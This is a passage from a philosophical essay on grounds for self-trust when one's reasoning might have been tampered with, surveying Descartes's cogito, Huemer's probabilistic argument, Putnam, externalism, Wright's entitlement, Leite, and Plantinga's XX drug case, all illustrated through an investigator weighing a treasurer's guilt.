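It is also unclear whether the theorems apply to people. An investigator has no fixed list of axioms from which all her beliefs follow. She changes her mind, weighs probabilities, and hears things from colleagues. Even if some formal system described her reasoning perfectly, the theorems would limit only what she could *prove* about it, and she has never had a proof that her eyesight is reliable or that the bank is honest. Weaver's machine can check any particular proof the assistant hands over, but it can't approve all of them in advance. The investigator can likewise check her case against the treasurer one step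 at a time, and ask an auditor to do the same, without first proving that everything she concludes is true.

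## Grounds for trusting oneself without a test

Every check the investigator makes relies on some part of her judgment that she has not checked. To believe anything, she has to trust that part without a test. Philosophers have proposed several reasons why people are entitled to do this. Most of them were thinking of deceiving demons and brains in vats, so their reasons may not hold for someone whose reasoning a controller has altered, or who has heard a credible warning of such tampering.

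### Descartes's good God

Descartes argues that even an all-powerful deceiver could not make him wrong about his own existence, since he has to exist to be deceived. Philosophers call this argument the *cogito*, Latin for "I think". It works even if the deceiver alters his reasoning, because someone who reasons badly still exists. But very little follows from it, and an investigator who is sure that she exists may still not know whether she can add.

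To get beyond the cogito, Descartes asks what makes him so sure of it. He decides that it is only that he perceives it clearly and distinctly, and he provisionally adopts the rule that whatever he perceives this way is true. But he has already found a reason to doubt that two and three make five, which seems just as clear while he thinks about it. So he sets out to prove that God exists and does not deceive.

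Descartes finds in his mind the idea of a perfect being. He argues that a cause must contain at least as much reality as its effect, so only a perfect being could have produced this idea. He also holds that deception comes from a defect, so a perfect being would not deceive him. Since he still makes mistakes, he has to explain which ones such a God would allow. He answers that people go wrong when they freely choose to judge what they do not clearly understand, which is their own fault. But they cannot help believing what they perceive clearly and distinctly. If such a belief were false, God would be to blame for making them that way, so he concludes that all such beliefs must be true.

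Antoine Arnauld, who read the *Meditations* before it was published, objected that Descartes seems to rely on clear and distinct perception to prove that God exists, and then to rely on God to prove that clear and distinct perception is trustworthy. Philosophers call this the *Cartesian circle*. The reasoning would be viciously circular if Descartes accepted his premises about God *because* he already trusted clear and distinct perception. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, teachers often present him as making this mistake, but scholars generally agree that his text does not support the charge.

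Some of Descartes's defenders think the demon could never deceive him about a few truths, including the cogito and the premises of his argument for God, and that he uses these to establish the rule that whatever he perceives clearly and distinctly is true. But one of those premises is that a cause must have at least as much reality as its effect, and it is hard to see why this should be safer than two and three making five, which Descartes lists among the things he can doubt.

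Other defenders of Descartes think that nothing is immune to doubt. On their reading, he accepts each premise only because he cannot help believing it while he has it clearly in view. This avoids the circle, but once he has finished the proof and begun thinking about something else, he can doubt it just as he doubted the sum. The Encyclopedia entry compares him to Sisyphus, whose boulder always rolled back down the hill. Lex Newman and Alan Nelson suggest that, with enough meditation, Descartes comes to see God's existence and honesty as directly as he sees that two is an even number. He can then no longer conceive of a deceiving God, so he has no way to restart the doubt.

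This might remove Descartes's doubt and still leave him open to error. Wright's hypnotised subject was completely confident in a proof he could not follow, and a hypnotist could make someone equally confident in the principle about causes. A controller would also have reason to make doubt inconceivable. Descartes could reply that the hypnotised subject only *seems* to perceive things clearly and distinctly, but then the subject needs some way to tell when he really does.

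The investigator has a simpler reason not to rely on Descartes's guarantee: it would not have covered her conclusion about the treasurer, which was only probable. Even if a good God exists, he evidently does not prevent people from forging ledgers or drugging one another.

### The odds against a demon

Leitz's point that no observation can change the probability that a person is a brain in a vat assumes that a vat would produce exactly the experiences she has. The philosopher Michael Huemer questions this assumption in *Serious Theories and Skeptical Theories* (2016). A broad version of the hypothesis specifies only that scientists are stimulating her brain to produce experiences of some kind, so she could experience anything.

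To show what "anything" would mostly be like, Huemer programmed a computer to give each of a million dots on a screen a random colour. He made 200 of these pictures, and all of them looked like static. He is confident that someone could watch for a lifetime without seeing a recognisable object. If every possible sequence of experiences were equally likely, a brain in a vat would almost certainly experience a meaningless jumble. (Page used similar reasoning against Boltzmann brains.)

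A skeptic will answer that scientists do not choose experiences at random. Huemer therefore considers what the scientists would have to be like to produce the experiences people actually have. They would have to want to simulate a rather ordinary life, when they might instead want to give the brain constant pleasure, make it laugh, or improve its morals. Their equipment could never visibly stall, and they would have to write a program of perhaps billions of lines without one noticeable bug. Huemer gives no figure, but he thinks very few of the possible scientists would meet all these conditions.

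He relies only on broad features of experience, such as lasting objects and the absence of glitches, because any precise description of a person's life is improbable on both hypotheses. He also admits that someone with reliable senses would perceive chaos if the physical world were chaotic, so ordinary perception does not guarantee an orderly life either.

To illustrate the argument with invented figures, suppose a person initially believes there is a 1 percent chance that a demon controls her experience. If one does, she would have an orderly, ordinary life one time in 10,000, compared with half the time if her experience comes from ordinary perception.

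| Hypothesis | Probability before any experience | Chance of an orderly, ordinary life | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary perception | 99% | 50% | 0.495 |
| A demon who might produce anything | 1% | 0.01% | 0.000001 |
| A demon bent on producing an ordinary life | At most 0.0001% | 100% | At most 0.000001 |

By Bayes' rule, her experience lowers the chance of a demon from 1 percent to about two in a million.

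The skeptic can avoid this by specifying a demon bent on producing exactly the life she has, as in the last row. This hypothesis predicts her experience perfectly, so no observation counts against it. But this demon is only one of the many included in the row above, so he gets only a share of their 1 percent. In a discussion on Econlib, Huemer points out that adding an assumption of this kind lowers the prior probability by at least as much as it raises the likelihood, because demons who produce an ordinary life on purpose cannot be more probable than demons who produce one for any reason.

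The argument assumes that some probabilities are reasonable to assign before any experience, which a determined skeptic will deny. Even people who accept such probabilities can differ widely. In *1% Skepticism*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel puts the combined chance of all radically skeptical scenarios at about 1 percent, some 5,000 times the result above. It is hard to imagine how anyone would settle this disagreement.

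Huemer's argument also requires a person to recognise that her experience is orderly. A mathematician who dreams of a proof may find it orderly until he wakes up. So the argument works against a demon who supplies false experiences to a sound mind, but much less well against one who alters judgment.

This argument gives the investigator hardly any protection against an ordinary controller. A bookkeeper need only slip some pages into a folder, whereas a demon has to simulate a world. Assuming a specific aim also lowers the probability much less for the bookkeeper than for the skeptic's demon, by a factor of three rather than 10,000. If there is a 5 percent chance that someone is controlling the investigator, and a controller would be equally willing to frame any of three people, then the chance of a controller bent on framing the treasurer is still 1.7 percent.

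### Putnam's argument from meaning

In *Reason, Truth and History* (1981), Hilary Putnam tried to show that people can rule out having always been brains in vats by thinking about what their words mean. He imagines an ant that happens to trace a line in the sand that looks like Winston Churchill. The ant has not drawn Churchill, because it has never had anything to do with him. Similarly, Putnam thinks a word refers to a thing only if its user has some suitable connection with that thing, such as having seen it or heard about it from people who have.

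Now take a brain that has spent its whole existence in a vat. It has never seen a vat or spoken to anyone who has. Its use of the word "vat" is connected only with whatever in the computer makes it seem to see vats. Putnam's argument can then go as follows:

1. When this brain thinks "I am a brain in a vat", its word "vat" refers at most to vats in the simulation.
2. The brain is not in a vat in the simulation, so its thought is false.
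3. When a normal person thinks "I am a brain in a vat", her thought is also false, because she isn't one.
4. So the thought is false whoever has it.

Many philosophers find this unsatisfying. To apply the argument to herself, a person seems to need to know what her word "vat" refers to, which is part of what is in doubt. And even if a lifelong brain in a vat cannot describe its situation in its own words, it is no better off.

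The argument does not help someone who was deceived or subverted only recently. If scientists put a man's brain in a vat last Tuesday, his word "vat" still refers to real vats, because he learned it from people who had seen them. He can therefore think "I am a brain in a vat" and be right. The investigator likewise knew what treasurers and ledgers were long before anyone could have interfered with her case. Her words refer to the real treasurer, which is why her beliefs about him can be false. Altering one of her inferences or planting a grudge would not change what most of her words mean.

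### Being reliable without proving it

*Externalists*, including the reliabilists, hold that a person's beliefs can be justified by facts she may be unable to detect by reflection. So if the investigator's judgment tends to produce true beliefs, it can justify her conclusions even if she hasn't first proved that it is reliable.

This covers altered reasoning as well as false information. Her conclusion is unjustified if a controller has ruined her judgment, and may be justified if nobody has tampered with it. But this doesn't tell her which is the case, and that is what she wanted to find out.

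Ernest Sosa tries to meet this concern by distinguishing two levels of knowledge. He compares a belief to an archer's shot, which may hit the target through skill or through a lucky gust of wind. He calls a belief *animal knowledge* if it is true because of the believer's competence. *Reflective knowledge* also requires the believer to have a well-founded view of how she formed the belief and why that way of forming beliefs can be trusted. Sosa finds a similar distinction in Descartes, who allowed that an atheist could see clearly that a triangle's angles add up to two right angles. Descartes denied that this was true knowledge, because the atheist could not rule out a deceiver.

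Sosa replaces Descartes's God with a general picture of people and their place in nature, including how eyes work and why memory is usually accurate. People must use their eyes and memories to build this picture, but Sosa thinks this circularity is harmless, because nobody could explain human knowledge in general without using some of it.

Barry Stroud objected that this leaves a person able to say only that *if* her picture of her faculties is true, then she knows a great deal. Someone with a false picture could say the same. A subverted investigator could explain that she is experienced, that experienced people who check their work twice are usually right, and that she vividly remembers checking hers twice. Sosa can correctly answer that only a competent thinker is right to say such things, but only someone else can use that fact to tell a competent thinker from a subverted one.

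Wright, in *The Perils of Dogmatism*, makes the related complaint that externalism "merely points to a congenial possibility". He distinguishes having a justification from being in a position to claim one. A child who sees a bird may have every right to believe it is there, but an adult who says she knows it is a blue jay can't dismiss the question of whether she can tell a blue jay from a robin.

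Wright argues that externalists claim too much if they reply that the skeptic cannot know his premise that nobody can rule out a deceiving demon. If a demon were deceiving everyone, nobody could rule him out, so anyone who knew about the demon could also know the skeptic's premise. The externalist would therefore have to show that nobody could know about the demon. But by externalist standards, someone might know about him if a suitably reliable process had produced the belief.

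### Trust as a right

Wright's own answer is *entitlement*. In his 1991 paper, he only suspected that people have an unearned warrant for believing they are awake. *Warrant for Nothing* (Wright 2004) explains where such a warrant might come from.

Wright imagines counting the books on a shelf and getting 26. He relies on his eyes and memory, and on the books not popping in and out of existence while he counts. He could have his eyes tested, but he would have to use them to read the optician's report. He argues that responsible inquiry can't require people to check everything, because every check relies on something unchecked. People who tried would never finish, and would be no safer at any point.

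He calls something a *presupposition* of an inquiry if doubting it would commit a person to doubting the inquiry. Provided the inquiry is valuable enough to be worth the risk, she is entitled to rely on a presupposition if it meets two conditions:

- She has no sufficient reason to believe that it is false.
- Any attempt to justify it would rely on further presuppositions that are no more secure, and so on without end.

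Wright expressly includes the proper working of perception, memory and intellect, so entitlement covers the assumption that one's reasoning has not been altered as well as the assumption that one's information is not false. It does not cover every assumption. Someone who predicts the winners at Newmarket by rolling dice assumes that the dice are a reliable guide, but he is not entitled to, because he could easily compare his predictions with the results. The same goes for someone who uses a crystal ball, as long as he is willing to check its predictions by other means.

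Wright at first separated entitlement from merely acting on an assumption. A starving Robinson Crusoe who finds some strange fruit should eat it, since he will die otherwise, but this gives him no reason to expect it to be nourishing. *On Epistemic Entitlement (II)* (Wright 2014) gives a case closer to the investigator's, in which a man has to measure a table and his only tape measure may be inaccurate. He can use it and treat the answer as provisional, but he can't sensibly believe the answer while staying undecided about the tape. Wright concludes that entitlement has to permit trust that leaves no room for doubt. The investigator could trust her judgment in this way before the warning. Afterwards she is more like the man with the tape measure, and she may have to use her judgment only because she has no other.

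Wright compares entitlements to moral rights, which people can have without knowing it. In *Against (neo-Wittgensteinian) entitlements*, Annalisa Coliva objects that he never says what these unearned warrants are. In her view, his arguments show at most that it is rational to *assume* one is not dreaming, because inquiry is useful and cannot proceed otherwise. They give no reason to think one is actually awake. She regards this as a practical benefit, which a skeptic could grant. In *Entitlement and rationality*, Jenkins (2007) examines several ways of showing that entitlement makes acceptance rational in the relevant sense, and finds that none succeeds.

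Another worry, which Wright calls *leaching*, is that a lack of evidence for the assumptions will spread to everything built on them. Suppose, as before, that the probability of the treasurer's guilt is 98 percent if the investigator's judgment is sound and one in three if it is not. If she is 99 percent sure that her judgment is sound, she should be about 97 percent confident of his guilt, but if she is only 60 percent sure, she should be about 72 percent confident. Entitlement permits her to trust her judgment, but it is unclear what probability corresponds to that permission. *Epistemic entitlement, epistemic risk and leaching* (2022) sets out the worry in Bayesian terms and offers defenders of entitlement two ways to answer it.

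Alston's defence is practical. He concludes that track-record arguments cannot separate good sources from bad ones, but argues that it is reasonable to keep using perception, memory and reasoning because people everywhere rely on them, these habits are deeply entrenched, and nobody has anything better to replace them with. He thinks it is also reasonable to take these sources to be reliable, since a person cannot sensibly use a source while denying that it is reliable. Coliva's objection applies here too, since having no alternative to one's memory does not make it accurate. Alston also defends the habits of people in general, which would do little to reassure the investigator if someone had altered hers.

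Richard Foley argues in *Intellectual Trust in Oneself and Others* (2001) that people have no guarantee their faculties are reliable and must put some faith in them, however carefully they think. He holds that people can be rational if their opinions would survive their own deepest criticism, and he accepts that a demon's victim could be rational in this sense and wrong about nearly everything. This standard is too easy for a subverted reasoner to meet, because a controller can weaken the reasoner's self-criticism, which makes her opinions more likely to survive it.

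But Foley also argues that self-trust commits people to trusting others to some degree, because other people have similar faculties and are the source of much of what anyone believes. The investigator can't cite trust in herself as a reason to ignore her colleague, since his mind presumably deserves trust without a test if hers does.

### Wright and Leite on common sense

Adam Leite thinks that people need no theory of unearned warrant to dismiss the idea that an evil demon is deceiving them. In *How to Take Skepticism Seriously* (2009), he starts from what people ordinarily believe, including that there are no evil demons, and asks why the skeptic's argument should move them. Nothing supports the suggestion that a demon is deceiving them, so they may reject it as they would any other silly story.

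The skeptic will say that this begs the question, because a demon's victim would also believe there were no demons. Leite replies with the example of a man who slurs his words when drunk but is sure he is speaking clearly. When sober, he can still know that he is speaking clearly, because he has good evidence that he lacks when drunk, even though when drunk he thinks he has it.

Leite defends this approach in a 2024 book of the same title. Wright (2025), in *So, Was Moore Basically Right?*, replies that skepticism is troubling because people's own standards for knowledge seem to conflict with their claims to have it, and that the approach misses this. Repeating the claims is like answering Zeno's paradoxes of motion by insisting that things obviously move.

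Wright describes a student who sees that the town clock reads 10.51. She infers that it is 10.51, and then, because the clock shows that time, that the clock is accurate. Like Roxanne, she has learned nothing about its accuracy. Wright thinks anyone who uses ordinary knowledge to rule out a demon is doing the same thing. If the student looks at her watch and claims to know the time, she is committed to the watch not having stopped, her eyes working, and there being a physical world for her to see. She can't claim to know the time while she is undecided about these things, so she can't use that knowledge to settle them.

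In a passage that Wright quotes from the book, Leite argues that evidence can decisively count against a hypothesis even if someone undecided about it could not have used that evidence to reject it. Wright says this is simply wrong when the hypothesis is the skeptic's, because the undecided person would have to reject the hypothesis before she could cite the evidence. He concludes that all knowledge rests on assumptions that nobody has earned the right to make through inquiry, and that the skeptic's mistake is to think this discredits the knowledge.

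Leite and Wright seem to be partly answering different questions. Leite's example gives good reason to think that a sober man can know he is sober, even though a drunk man would also think himself sober. Wright makes a good case that the sober man could not prove it to a doubter by describing how clear his own voice sounds to him.

They disagree much less about cases where there is a real reason for doubt. Leite says that if people had a good reason to believe a hypothesis like the skeptic's, they would have to set aside the evidence it puts in question. If a sober friend tells the man he is slurring, he should not settle the matter by listening to himself. Wright holds that a good enough reason to think one's faculties are faulty would end the entitlement to trust them.

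### When there is a reason for suspicion

Alvin Plantinga argues that a reason for doubt can be impossible to reason away if it covers enough of a person's thinking. He imagines a man who learns that he has taken XX, a drug that makes 95 percent of the people who take it thoroughly unreliable thinkers. The man now has a defeater for his belief that his faculties are reliable, and therefore for every other belief they produce. He might think of an excellent argument that he is among the lucky 5 percent, but he would have to use the same faculties to judge it, and the unreliable 95 percent might find their own arguments excellent too.

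The man's doubt about his faculties also threatens his reason for doubting them, since he used the same faculties to learn about the drug. Plantinga compares this with Hume's account of reason and the skeptic weakening each other. The man doubts his faculties, then doubts his reason for doubting them, and so trusts them again. Then he remembers the drug, the defeater returns, and the cycle repeats. Elga's calculation for Labelscramble broke a similar loop, but the man could not do the calculation without trusting his faculties.

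Plantinga thinks that people who believe in evolution but not in God, or anything like God, have in effect taken XX. He sets out the argument in *Warrant and Proper Function* (1993). In outline:

1. Natural selection rewards behaviour that helps creatures survive and reproduce, whether or not the beliefs behind it are true.
2. So if evolution produced human minds and nothing like God guided it, the probability that those minds are reliable is low, or nobody can tell what it is.
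3. Someone who believes that this is how her mind arose, and who accepts step 2, has a defeater for her belief that it is reliable.
4. That gives her a defeater for all her beliefs, including her belief that this is how her mind arose.

Plantinga's best-known illustration of the first step is a prehistoric man called Paul, who wants to pet a tiger and believes the best way to do it is to run away from it. Paul's beliefs are absurd, but they keep him alive. Plantinga also calculates that if a creature had 1,000 independent beliefs, each as likely to be false as true, the chance that at least three quarters of them were true would be less than one in 10⁵⁸.

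But a creature forms thousands of beliefs with the same eyes and memory, so they tend to be right or wrong together. Paul's mistaken belief also helps him only while it happens to cancel out his strange desire. If he wanted to get close to a rabbit to catch it for supper, the same belief would make him run away and go hungry. Many critics therefore reject the second step, at least for beliefs about tigers and rabbits. It is harder to say how natural selection should have affected the accuracy of beliefs about metaphysics.

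Michael Bergmann, in *Commonsense Naturalism* (2002), questions the third step. Even if reliable minds are improbable given evolution without God, a person may have other evidence that her own mind is reliable. He borrows a case that Plantinga had used for a different purpose. A man had the motive and opportunity to steal an embarrassing letter, and a witness says she saw him near the office. But he clearly remembers walking alone in the woods all afternoon. Although the public evidence makes his guilt probable, he is still entitled to believe he is innocent. Bergmann suggests that people have similarly direct evidence of their own reliability. Following Reid, he points to how ridiculous it seems to suppose that all one's faculties are misleading.

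This is a reasonable reply for someone who has only read about evolution. It is much less convincing for the man who has taken XX, since the drug's other victims may also find the idea that something is wrong with them ridiculous. The letter case also changes if a controller might have planted the memory of the walk. On Bergmann's own view of circular arguments, neither man could use the source he doubts to restore his trust in it.

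The grounds for self-trust are therefore much stronger against a demon that a philosopher has imagined than against a controller that a colleague has reported. Philosophers describe demons whether or not there are any, so hearing about one does not make it more likely that one exists. The colleague could be mistaken, but his warning is evidence because he was far more likely to give it if someone really was steering her.

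If the investigator saw only a 1 percent chance that she was being controlled, as she might for anyone, she could be about 97 percent confident that the treasurer was guilty. On the earlier figures, the warning lowered her confidence to 54 percent, assuming nobody could have planted it. She could not then claim to *know* that he did it by either Wright's standard or Leite's, although a 54 percent suspicion may well be worth pursuing.

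A specific reason for doubt also need not undermine trust in everything. In 2004 Wright suggested limiting his rule about careless measurement to presuppositions that a person has specific reason to question. If a colleague tells the investigator that someone has been tampering with her memory of the interviews, she loses the right to trust that memory but can still trust her arithmetic. She can still add up the payments, and she can ask the witnesses again.

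If he tells her instead that someone has given her XX, Plantinga seems right that no argument of her own will restore her confidence. But a doctor who has not taken the drug could test her blood, find that she was immune, and know that her mind was sound before she could know it herself. Something from outside might also change her mind without any argument of hers, as a video did for the patient who had not known she was paralysed.
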